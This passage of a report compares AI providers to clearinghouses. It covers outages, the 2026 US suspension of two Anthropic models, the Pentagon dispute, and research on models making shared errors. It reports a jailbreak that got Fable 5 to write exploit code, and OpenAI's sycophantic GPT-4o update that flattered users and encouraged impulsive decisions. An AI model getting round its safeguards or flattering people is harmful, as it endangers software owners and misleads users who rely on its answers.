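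A second subscription isn't enough to prepare for an outage, because software that uses one provider's API won't switch to another unless programmers have built that in. A coding tool may also stay unavailable until someone connects it to another model. Ticong suggests that companies test a backup by temporarily removing access to the main model. Staff should be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rewriting their instructions or waiting for an engineer. A backup that passes this test would also help if a government ordered the main provider to withdraw a model.

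Better preparation could also make overload more likely. On September 3, people who moved to another chatbot presumably did so gradually, after trying the first one a few times. If thousands of companies had programmed their software to switch at the first error, their requests would have reached the next provider within seconds.

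## The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for almost three weeks because the US government had ordered the company to restrict access to them. Nothing had broken, unlike in the September outages, which were faults that the companies repaired within hours. A clearinghouse would call the cost of such an order a non-default loss, because no member had failed to pay.

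Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that block dangerous requests, particularly about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations to find and fix weaknesses in software.

### An order aimed at some users that stopped both models for all

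At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive under the export-control laws, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

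Customers had almost no warning. Anthropic may have had some. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's other models remained available, including the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8.

A clearinghouse could probably have obeyed such an order without closing. It knows its members, and the members know their clients, so it could shut out the people named and let everyone else trade. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the research firm Forrester, argues that Anthropic could have blocked only foreigners if it had kept citizenship records. But Anthropic would also have had to show that its resellers and business customers could do the same. A company with staff in ten countries would have had to sort its employees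 by citizenship before any of them, or any program working for them, could send a request.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited slightly longer, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

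### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The administration cited national security and feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, whose *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had worded requests so that Fable 5 identified several software weaknesses. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how an attacker could use the weakness.

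Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing special. All eight other models it tried, some much weaker and two from OpenAI, could write the same code. It also argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that the order also took the models away from people defending their own software.

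Others thought that Anthropic had invited the order by presenting Mythos as too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who said a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition.

Anthropic's objection is strong if officials wanted to keep this particular ability from attackers, who could have used another model. It is weaker if officials feared that a small bypass was the first sign of a larger one, because a short halt to investigate might then have been reasonable. But Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics, so it had little to investigate at first.

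Amazon also had conflicting interests. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and rented it machines, but it sold rival models too. Roytburg found analysts who suspected a competitive motive and others who thought the researchers were genuinely alarmed. The public evidence doesn't show which view is right.

Under the settlement, Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead, so customers who had waited for Fable 5 got back a slightly different model. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

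### What customers did

No one appears to have published how many customers moved to Opus 4.8, switched to a rival or waited. The consultancies that advise large companies expected little disruption. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Forrester thought most companies had not yet built anything important on it. Many could presumably return to the model they had used the week before. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* advised companies to choose a replacement for each task instead of relying on Anthropic's automatic fallback. It recommended pausing any task that could not tolerate a weaker or different model, or giving it back to people.

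The only detailed usage data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, compiled OpenRouter's weekly traffic in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Anthropic's traffic in the table is the total multiplied by Anthropic's share.

| Week | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) |
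|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| June 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
| June 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| June 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

The article concludes that rivals took customers from Anthropic during the ban. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell by 3.1 percentage points, but its traffic fell only about 5 percent and stayed about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out. The Chinese company Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 on June 16. The model cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5, reached 6.7 percent of traffic in two weeks, and would probably have won customers without the ban. OpenRouter's users can also change models more easily than a company with its own contract and software, so they are a poor guide to how most businesses behaved.

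Payment data do not show businesses leaving Anthropic. *Anthropic Tops OpenAI In Business AI Spending Despite Trump Feud* reports that 41 percent of the businesses in Ramp's sample paid the company in May. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* puts the share at 42.4 percent in June and 43.5 percent in July. But this measure counts any business that pays Anthropic anything, so it would still include a company that had moved half its work elsewhere.

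Ramp also found that in the month after Fable 5 returned, it made up 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on its models. If the ban had cost Anthropic 11.4 percent of its revenue for 19 days, the loss at the second quarter's rate would have been about $280 million, or 2.4 percent of that quarter's revenue. The actual loss was probably lower, since customers who switched to Opus 4.8 were still paying Anthropic. The company could easily absorb such a loss, but its customers' losses are unknown.

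### Moving a client and moving a task

When a clearing member fails, the clearinghouse has a record of the member's clients' contracts and margin. If another member agrees to take a client, the clearinghouse records the new member as responsible. The contracts keep the same price, size and expiry date, so the client doesn't have to check that they still work. The hard part is finding a willing member quickly, because the new member takes on the risk that the client won't pay.

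An AI customer can usually find another provider within minutes, since rivals want the business. The customer's own work is harder, because two models given the same instructions behave differently. The table shows a company that uses one model to answer customers' questions and has not prepared to switch, with an invented number of days.

| Step | Why it takes time | Working days |
|---|---|---|
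| Find every use of the model | Internal tools and suppliers' products may also call it, sometimes under another name | 1 |
| Rewrite the instructions and software | The new model may misread instructions tuned to the old one or use tools differently | 3 |
| Retest | Staff check 500 saved questions at three minutes each, or 25 hours | 3 |
| Obtain approvals | Company policy, promises to customers, data rules or industry regulations may require a review | 5 |

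The reasons come partly from Forrester and partly from *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected companies. The whole process takes 12 working days, the same as the number of weekdays between the order and the return of Fable 5. A company that began on Monday, June 15, would have finished on the evening of June 30, the day before Fable 5 returned. Waiting turned out to be sensible, though nobody could have known that in mid-June.

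The company could do almost all of this work in advance. Suppose it keeps a second model ready and retests it four times a year, which takes 12 staff days and costs $12,000 a year. If it loses $5,000 for each day without a model, switching in one day instead of 12 saves $55,000. The preparation pays for itself if the chance of such a stoppage is above about 22 percent a year. For a company that loses $50,000 a day, the threshold is about 2 percent. A standby model also helps during technical outages, so the real thresholds are lower.

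A survey by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that 81 percent of large companies use at least three families of models, according to DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot*. But these companies have not necessarily tested whether one model can replace another.

Moving from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 was the easiest switch because the customer kept the same provider, contract and data terms. A fallback model from the same provider protects a company if the authorities stop one model, but not if they bar the provider.

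### The Pentagon removes Anthropic

The Pentagon had already barred Anthropic from its own work. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3 Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

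In this case a user lost access while the hub kept running, and the user had months to prepare. In mid-June, about 100 days after the removal order, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. This is the nearest thing to a measurement of how quickly a large organization can switch. The Pentagon had a reason to make the move look easy, and it presumably started with the simplest tasks. Even so, with a firm deadline and a very large budget, it still had up to a third of its AI workflows left to move.

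Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In August a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim". On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law, two to one. The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing military work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) judged on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, that the court would probably agree.

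The fear that persuaded the majority applies to any hosted model, because a provider that can fix the model quickly from one place can also change what the model will do for a single customer.

In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation and described the harm as "relatively contained" and limited to one company, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Evidence from other customers supports this. Ramp's economist said that Anthropic's best month for winning business customers was the month the Pentagon applied the label, according to AI Directory.

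The harm could have been much wider. The original orders banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with the military, so every company that sold to the military would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Claude. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could still lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

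### A danger to users or a safeguard for everyone else

The June order can be read as showing another danger of depending on a hub, one that no fund covers. Even a clearinghouse's default fund generally excludes non-default losses, and AI customers have no fund at all. Gartner noted that most of their contracts did not provide for a government suspension. Compensation would not fully solve the problem anyway, because customers would still be without the model.

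A backup from a rival also protects less against a legal order than against a data-center fault, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all subject to the same government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners around the time of the Fable 5 dispute. The law firm Cravath (2026) reported in a newsletter that President Macron of France suggested Europeans would not buy American models if they feared that Washington might cut them off. Forrester replied to such fears that a foreign model merely exchanges one government's control for another's. This is a good argument against replacing an American provider with a foreign one, but a weaker argument against keeping a foreign model as a backup, which Forrester also recommends. Two governments are unlikely to stop both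 models in the same week.

The other reading is that society needs someone who can stop a dangerous model, and concentration makes this possible. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in one evening, which nobody could do with an open model. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this order did not follow a fair and transparent process set out in law.

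The two readings are compatible, and customers' ability to switch matters for both. In June a mistaken order could do little damage because the model was three days old. If officials discovered a serious flaw after a year, when hospitals and banks had built their systems around the model, they would have to weigh a possible attack against certain disruption, and they might leave a dangerous model running. Tested backups would reduce the harm from an unjustified order and make officials more willing to issue a justified one.

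Financial authorities prepare for a similar choice when they plan the resolution of a clearinghouse. In June the government waited two weeks after cutting off access to Mythos 5 before it allowed selected American organizations to use the model again. It could have decided in advance which users needed continued access and set a time limit on any emergency order. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again.

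## Do different users and different models make the same mistakes?

An outage or a government order is easy to notice because the model stops answering. A wrong answer is harder to notice because it looks like a right one, and many firms that use the same model may receive it on the same day. The biggest difference between an AI provider and a clearinghouse is that a model can create a loss inside every firm that uses it, while a clearinghouse mostly passes on losses that began somewhere else, as Nasdaq Clearing did when Einar Aas could not pay.

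If 100 accountants read a new tax rule separately, a few will probably misread it, and not all in the same way, but if 100 companies ask one model about the rule, they may all make the same mistake. Relying on one model is therefore more dangerous the more often its users make the same mistakes, and adding a second model helps less the more often it fails on the same questions as the first.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

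Suppose *n* firms each have a chance *p* of getting a wrong answer to some task. On average *np* of them are wrong, however closely their errors are linked. The links affect the spread around that average. Let *r* be the correlation between any two firms' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Each firm's error has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of firms adds *r* times as much. The variance of the total number of errors is therefore

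*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If 100 firms each have an error rate of 2 percent, they make two errors on average. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is 1.4 if the errors are independent and about 7.8 if the correlation *r* between them is 0.3. An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish the two cases, because it checks one firm's model on many questions and measures a 2 percent error rate either way.

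Dividing *n* by the last bracket gives the number of independent firms whose average error would vary as much as that of the real firms. For 100 firms and a correlation of 0.3 it is 3.3, and it can never exceed 1/*r*, however many firms there are. Even a very weak correlation matters when a provider has many customers. With a million customers and a correlation of only 0.001, the standard deviation of their total error is about 32 times what it would be if they erred independently.

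The correlation does not fully determine how bad the worst case is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses a simple model in which everyone occasionally errs together and errors are otherwise independent. In that model, 100 firms with a 2 percent error rate and a correlation of 0.3 are all wrong in about one case in 164, and an average of 1.4 are wrong in the other cases. If the errors were independent, at least ten of them would be wrong together in only about one case in 29,000. Sizing a default fund on the assumption that members fail independently likewise underestimates the risk that many fail at once.

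No one appears to have measured *r* for real companies. It should be close to 1 for two firms that ask the same model the same question, and much lower for a hospital and a shipping company that ask unrelated questions.

### Why firms might all choose the same algorithm

Economists and computer scientists use the word monoculture for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can threaten a whole field planted with one crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can make a group's decisions worse even without a shock, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than any alternative.

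Their setting is hiring. Suppose two firms each want to fill one job from the same three applicants, only one of whom is strong. The firms choose in random order. An algorithm ranks the strong applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent. For a human recruiter, the figures are 50, 30 and 20 percent. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant.

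| The firm uses | The other firm uses the algorithm | The other firm uses its own recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 40% | 47.5% |
| Its own recruiter | 38% | 41.25% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and each has a 40 percent chance of hiring the strong applicant. If both had kept their recruiters, each would have had a 41.25 percent chance. The chance is lower with the algorithm because the second firm to choose relies on the same ranking as the first instead of a new assessment. When the algorithm has put a weak applicant first, the next name on its list is the strong applicant only half the time, while a separate recruiter would pick the strong applicant from the remaining two 65 percent of the time. The loss in this invented example is small, but neither firm can avoid it alone.

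In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied outcome homogenization, the degree to which the same individuals get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They expected it to increase when systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model. In their tests, sharing training data reliably increased it, but sharing a foundation model gave mixed results that depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model to each task.

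Three years later, Kim, Garg and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 language models, 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model chosen at random from a mix made by five companies, about 20 percent got none. If all 20 firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter and turned away the other 75 percent. Some of the rejected applicants were surely unsuitable, so not every rejection was an error.

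### How often different models fail together

Kim and colleagues also used models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, on average | 42% | 60% |
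| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy mattered more. On Helm, the expected rate of agreement rose by about 2 percentage points if the models shared a developer, and from 60 to about 74 percent if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Choosing the two best models therefore gives a customer less variety than choosing two mediocre ones. Models from different companies can also make nearly the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although no public statement links the two.

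Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people fall for them too. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time, since it covers only questions that both missed.

Chen directly measured how often models fail together, using 67 models from 21 providers, including the strongest public models of mid-2026. The best model solved 83.6 percent of 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent. A customer who could use every model and choose perfectly among their answers would still have failed on those 17. All 18 models that Chen tried on 63 hard programming problems failed on the same five.

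The question format made a large difference to how often every model failed. On a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer choices from 79 of these questions, every model failed on ten of them. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures, and most business questions are not multiple-choice. However, the counts are small, and a mistake in a benchmark's answer key would also look like a failure of every model. Models that all fail can also give different wrong answers, in which case a firm that compared them would notice a problem.

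Researchers often summarize how alike models are by averaging the correlations between pairs. Chen proved that this average doesn't determine how often three or more models fail together.

| Question | Wrong models in group 1 | Wrong models in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so every pairwise correlation is the same. Yet all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in group 1 and on none in group 2. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model built from all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3 percent of the problems, less than half the true figure. A regulator who wanted to know how often a whole market would fail would have to count the cases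 where every model fails.

Companies also use language models to judge other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 such questions, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

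The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of the questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the majority vote. Judging what a sentence implies is partly a matter of taste, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. The people's votes were not fully independent either. They scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure on which the models scored 2.2 to 2.5.

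Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked whether it helps to choose a checker from another family. They gave true and false claims to 15 open models from five families, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *r* is again the correlation between their errors, the rate of joint acceptance is

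*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the verdicts. This is because, under the formula, a less accurate second model can cancel most of the benefit of a lower correlation. Two models that each accept 20 percent of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, would both accept 9.8 percent. Replacing one with a less similar model cuts this to 8.2 percent if the new model is equally accurate, but only to 9.5 percent if the new model accepts 25 percent of false claims.

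The results ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs of models, so a customer can find a second model that pairs well with its main one. But the customer has to test the pairs, because a different company's name on the product is weak evidence of a good match.

### Thirty AI investors and one fund

Shared errors are most dangerous when one user's action harms the others. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank bulletin by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), describes a simulation of something close to a bank run. Their longer working paper, *Ex Machina*, gives the details.

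In their game, 50 investors each hold one share in a fund, and 30 of them can sell early. A seller receives 1 at once, while an investor who stays receives up to 2, depending on the strength of the economy. The fund must sell assets at a loss to pay the sellers, which leaves less for those who stay. If the economy's strength is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, staying pays 1.4 when nobody sells but only 0.92 when the other 29 sell, so each investor should do what the others do. In a strong enough economy everyone should stay, and in a weak enough one everyone should sell.

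The researchers tested two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, in which a program learns the value of each action by trial and error. The programs learned separately, over 500,000 rounds. In one version of the game, the fund sometimes lost everything but otherwise paid more, so the average payoff was unchanged. A rational investor who cared only about averages would have ignored this, but all 30 programs learned to sell, even when the economy was strong. Each default lowered a program's estimate of the value of staying. Once selling looked better, the program rarely tried staying again, so it seldom corrected that estimate, even though staying would have paid more.

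The other kind of investor was a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which the researchers asked 30 separate times with the same instructions. These investors ignored the default risk and made the right choice when the economy was very strong or very weak. In between those extremes, some sold while others stayed. When each investor received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the economy, their expectations of one another became similar and they followed nearly the same rule.

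The two results have opposite implications for monoculture. Programs that shared no model made the same mistake because they had the same learning method and similar experiences. Copies of a single model disagreed, and giving them private information made them more alike. Different data may therefore not always make firms behave differently, though the copies were following a sensible rule, not making an error.

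The simulation shows that the type of AI can determine whether a run occurs, even if the economy and the investors' goals are the same. It does not show how companies that use one provider would behave in a crisis. All the language-model investors were copies of one model, so the researchers could not compare a market with one model against a market with several. The investors had no clients, past trades or instructions, and the experiment did not include a faulty update that changed them all at once. Each investor also chose only once, while real investors watch prices fall and decide again.

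### Claude and ChatGPT in 2025

Three overlapping bugs in Claude in August and early September 2025 show how one provider's errors reach its customers. The bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers without stopping them. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's account, Anthropic's software began on August 5 to send a small share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the model drop the most likely next word.

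The routing bug at first affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent in one hour on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Among customers who used the same model through Amazon, the bug never affected more than 0.18 percent of requests.

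Anthropic's tests did not detect the problem. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" and that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A small share of misrouted requests is also hard to detect. Suppose a model normally fails on 5 percent of tasks, but on 20 percent of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises to 5.12 percent, which a test of 1,000 questions could not distinguish from random variation. If 16 percent are misrouted, it rises to 7.4 percent, which the same test probably would detect.

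The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different machines, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company acknowledged the first two problems on September 9, five weeks after the first bug appeared. Customers who had acted on a bad answer in early August had no reason to recheck it until then.

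The withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, was closer to a mistake that reaches everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company released it on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It endorsed users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time and gave them a single default personality.

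OpenAI had added a training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it thinks this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Asking users whether they like an answer can't reveal that the model is pleasing them too much. By Sunday, April 27, the company recognized the problem and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

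OpenAI's update changed the model's manner in every conversation where it replaced the old version, so users' errors were correlated. Anthropic's bugs had a few common causes but affected scattered requests, so two firms asking Claude the same question at the same time could get one good answer and one bad one. The correlation between Anthropic customers' errors was therefore probably low, but with so many customers even a low correlation produces large swings in the total number of errors.

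The problem recurred in March and April 2026, when the quality of Claude Code declined. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that erased the model's record of its own reasoning, and added an instruction that limited the length of answers. At first, neither employees' everyday use nor Anthropic's tests reproduced the faults. Broader tests later showed that the length instruction alone had lowered performance by 3 percent on one test. Companies that used the same models through the API were unaffected, because all three changes were in the product built around the models.

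### Different prompts and better models

One objection is that customers do not use a model in its raw form. A bank adds its own instructions, documents and client records, so two banks with different records should get different answers. The faults at Anthropic partly support this, since their effect depended on the product and cloud company a customer used. So do the mixed results that Bommasani and colleagues obtained with adapted models.

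But private data can correct only errors on subjects the data cover. If a model wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, two hospitals with different patients will still get the same wrong advice unless their own documents cover that drug. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that changing a model's instructions and settings did not restore much variety to the code it wrote. *Model Monoculture Risk* (2026), a conceptual paper on banking, argues that adapted models inherit the blind spots of the model underneath. It offers no measurements, but it points out that bank rules require each bank to test its own model, and every bank can pass while all of them rely on the same flawed one.

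Others reply that one good model may beat many poor ones. Kim and colleagues found some support for this in a second hiring simulation, in which each firm could fill only one job. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used the latest model from one of five companies, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did. Applicants, however, did better on average when all firms used a single model, because those who received offers tended to receive several and could choose the one they preferred. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much a hiring market can lose through shared advice and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. It leaves open whether this holds in other theoretical models of monoculture.

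Chen's results also support using the best single model. In a test with 15 models, software trained to send each question to the most suitable model answered 90.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.1 percent for the best model alone. Stronger versions of the software did no better.

Averages are not enough to decide the question, because customers and governments may care more about rare disasters. The table compares 100 firms under three arrangements. For the shared model, it uses Chen's simple pattern, in which all the firms occasionally fail together.

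| Arrangement | Average number wrong | Ten or more wrong | Twenty or more wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, 2% error rate, independent | 2 | 1 case in 29,000 | Practically never |
| Separate models, 5% error rate, independent | 5 | 1 case in 35 | 1 case in 10 million |
| One shared model, 2% error rate, correlation 0.3 | 2 | 1 case in 164 | 1 case in 164 |

Separate models would be safer than the shared one if they were equally accurate. If they are weaker, as in the second row, they cause more errors on average and more moderately bad days, and their only advantage is that they almost never fail on a large scale. That advantage matters little for marketing copy, where 100 bad texts do about 100 times as much harm as one. It could matter a great deal for hospitals or banks, where 100 simultaneous failures may overwhelm whoever has to deal with them. Real models share errors, so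 using different models gives less of this protection than the table suggests.

Firms can themselves measure some of the errors that models share, without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues propose giving two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do so share an error. The check misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

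A company that has saved questions with known answers can check directly whether its main and backup models make the same mistakes. Suppose the main model is wrong on 20 of 500 such questions and the backup on 25. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one question. If both are wrong on ten, comparing their answers can expose at most half of the main model's mistakes. A company that already retests its backup several times a year needs no extra tests for this, only a list of the questions each model got wrong.

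## EU, UK and US rules for critical technology suppliers

A company can test whether two models make the same mistakes, but it can't see how many other companies rely on the same supplier. Financial regulators can find out, because they can make every bank list its suppliers. The European Union and Britain use this information to identify the technology companies that finance depends on most and oversee them directly. By early December 2026, the EU had designated 19 suppliers and Britain nine. Neither list included a company whose main business is training AI models.

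### How the EU chooses its critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, clearinghouses and most other financial firms. It makes each firm responsible for its technology, including what it buys from suppliers. It also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and markets, designate some of those suppliers as critical to the financial sector.

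ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how they made the first list. Every financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts, and the authorities collected these registers. They then judged each large supplier on how much a failure would damage the financial system, how important its customers were, how far those customers used it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace. A company that the authorities consider critical has six weeks to object, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

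They published these 19 names on November 18, 2025:

| Main business | Companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Data centers | Equinix, InterXion (Digital Realty) |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

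Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI labs' models through their clouds, but Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list. The law's definition of a technology service looks broad enough to cover a hosted model, so the two labs are probably absent for practical reasons. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon has its contract with Amazon, and few banks had handed critical work to AI when they filled in the registers.

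The authorities update the list every year, according to *DORA* (2025), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis. They do not appear to have published a second list by early December 2026. Seyfferth reported on December 2 in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (2026) that European supervisors expect AI companies to come under direct oversight. The law also allows a lab to request designation.

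Overseeing cloud providers does not fill this gap. In June 2026, Fable 5 became unavailable on all three big clouds while the clouds themselves kept running. On September 3, Claude failed on a morning when Amazon and Google reported no cloud outage.

### What EU overseers can demand

Each critical supplier has a Lead Overseer, which is whichever of the three authorities has the firms with the most assets among the supplier's customers, according to Springlex's copy of the legal text, *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022). Under the articles on its powers, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, the Lead Overseer can demand contracts, audit reports, incident reports and details of subcontractors. It can also summon managers, enter offices and data centers, and seal records.

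A supplier that refuses faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, so the total cannot exceed about 0.5 percent of annual turnover. A company with sales of €50 billion a year would pay up to €1.37 million a day, or about €250 million in all.

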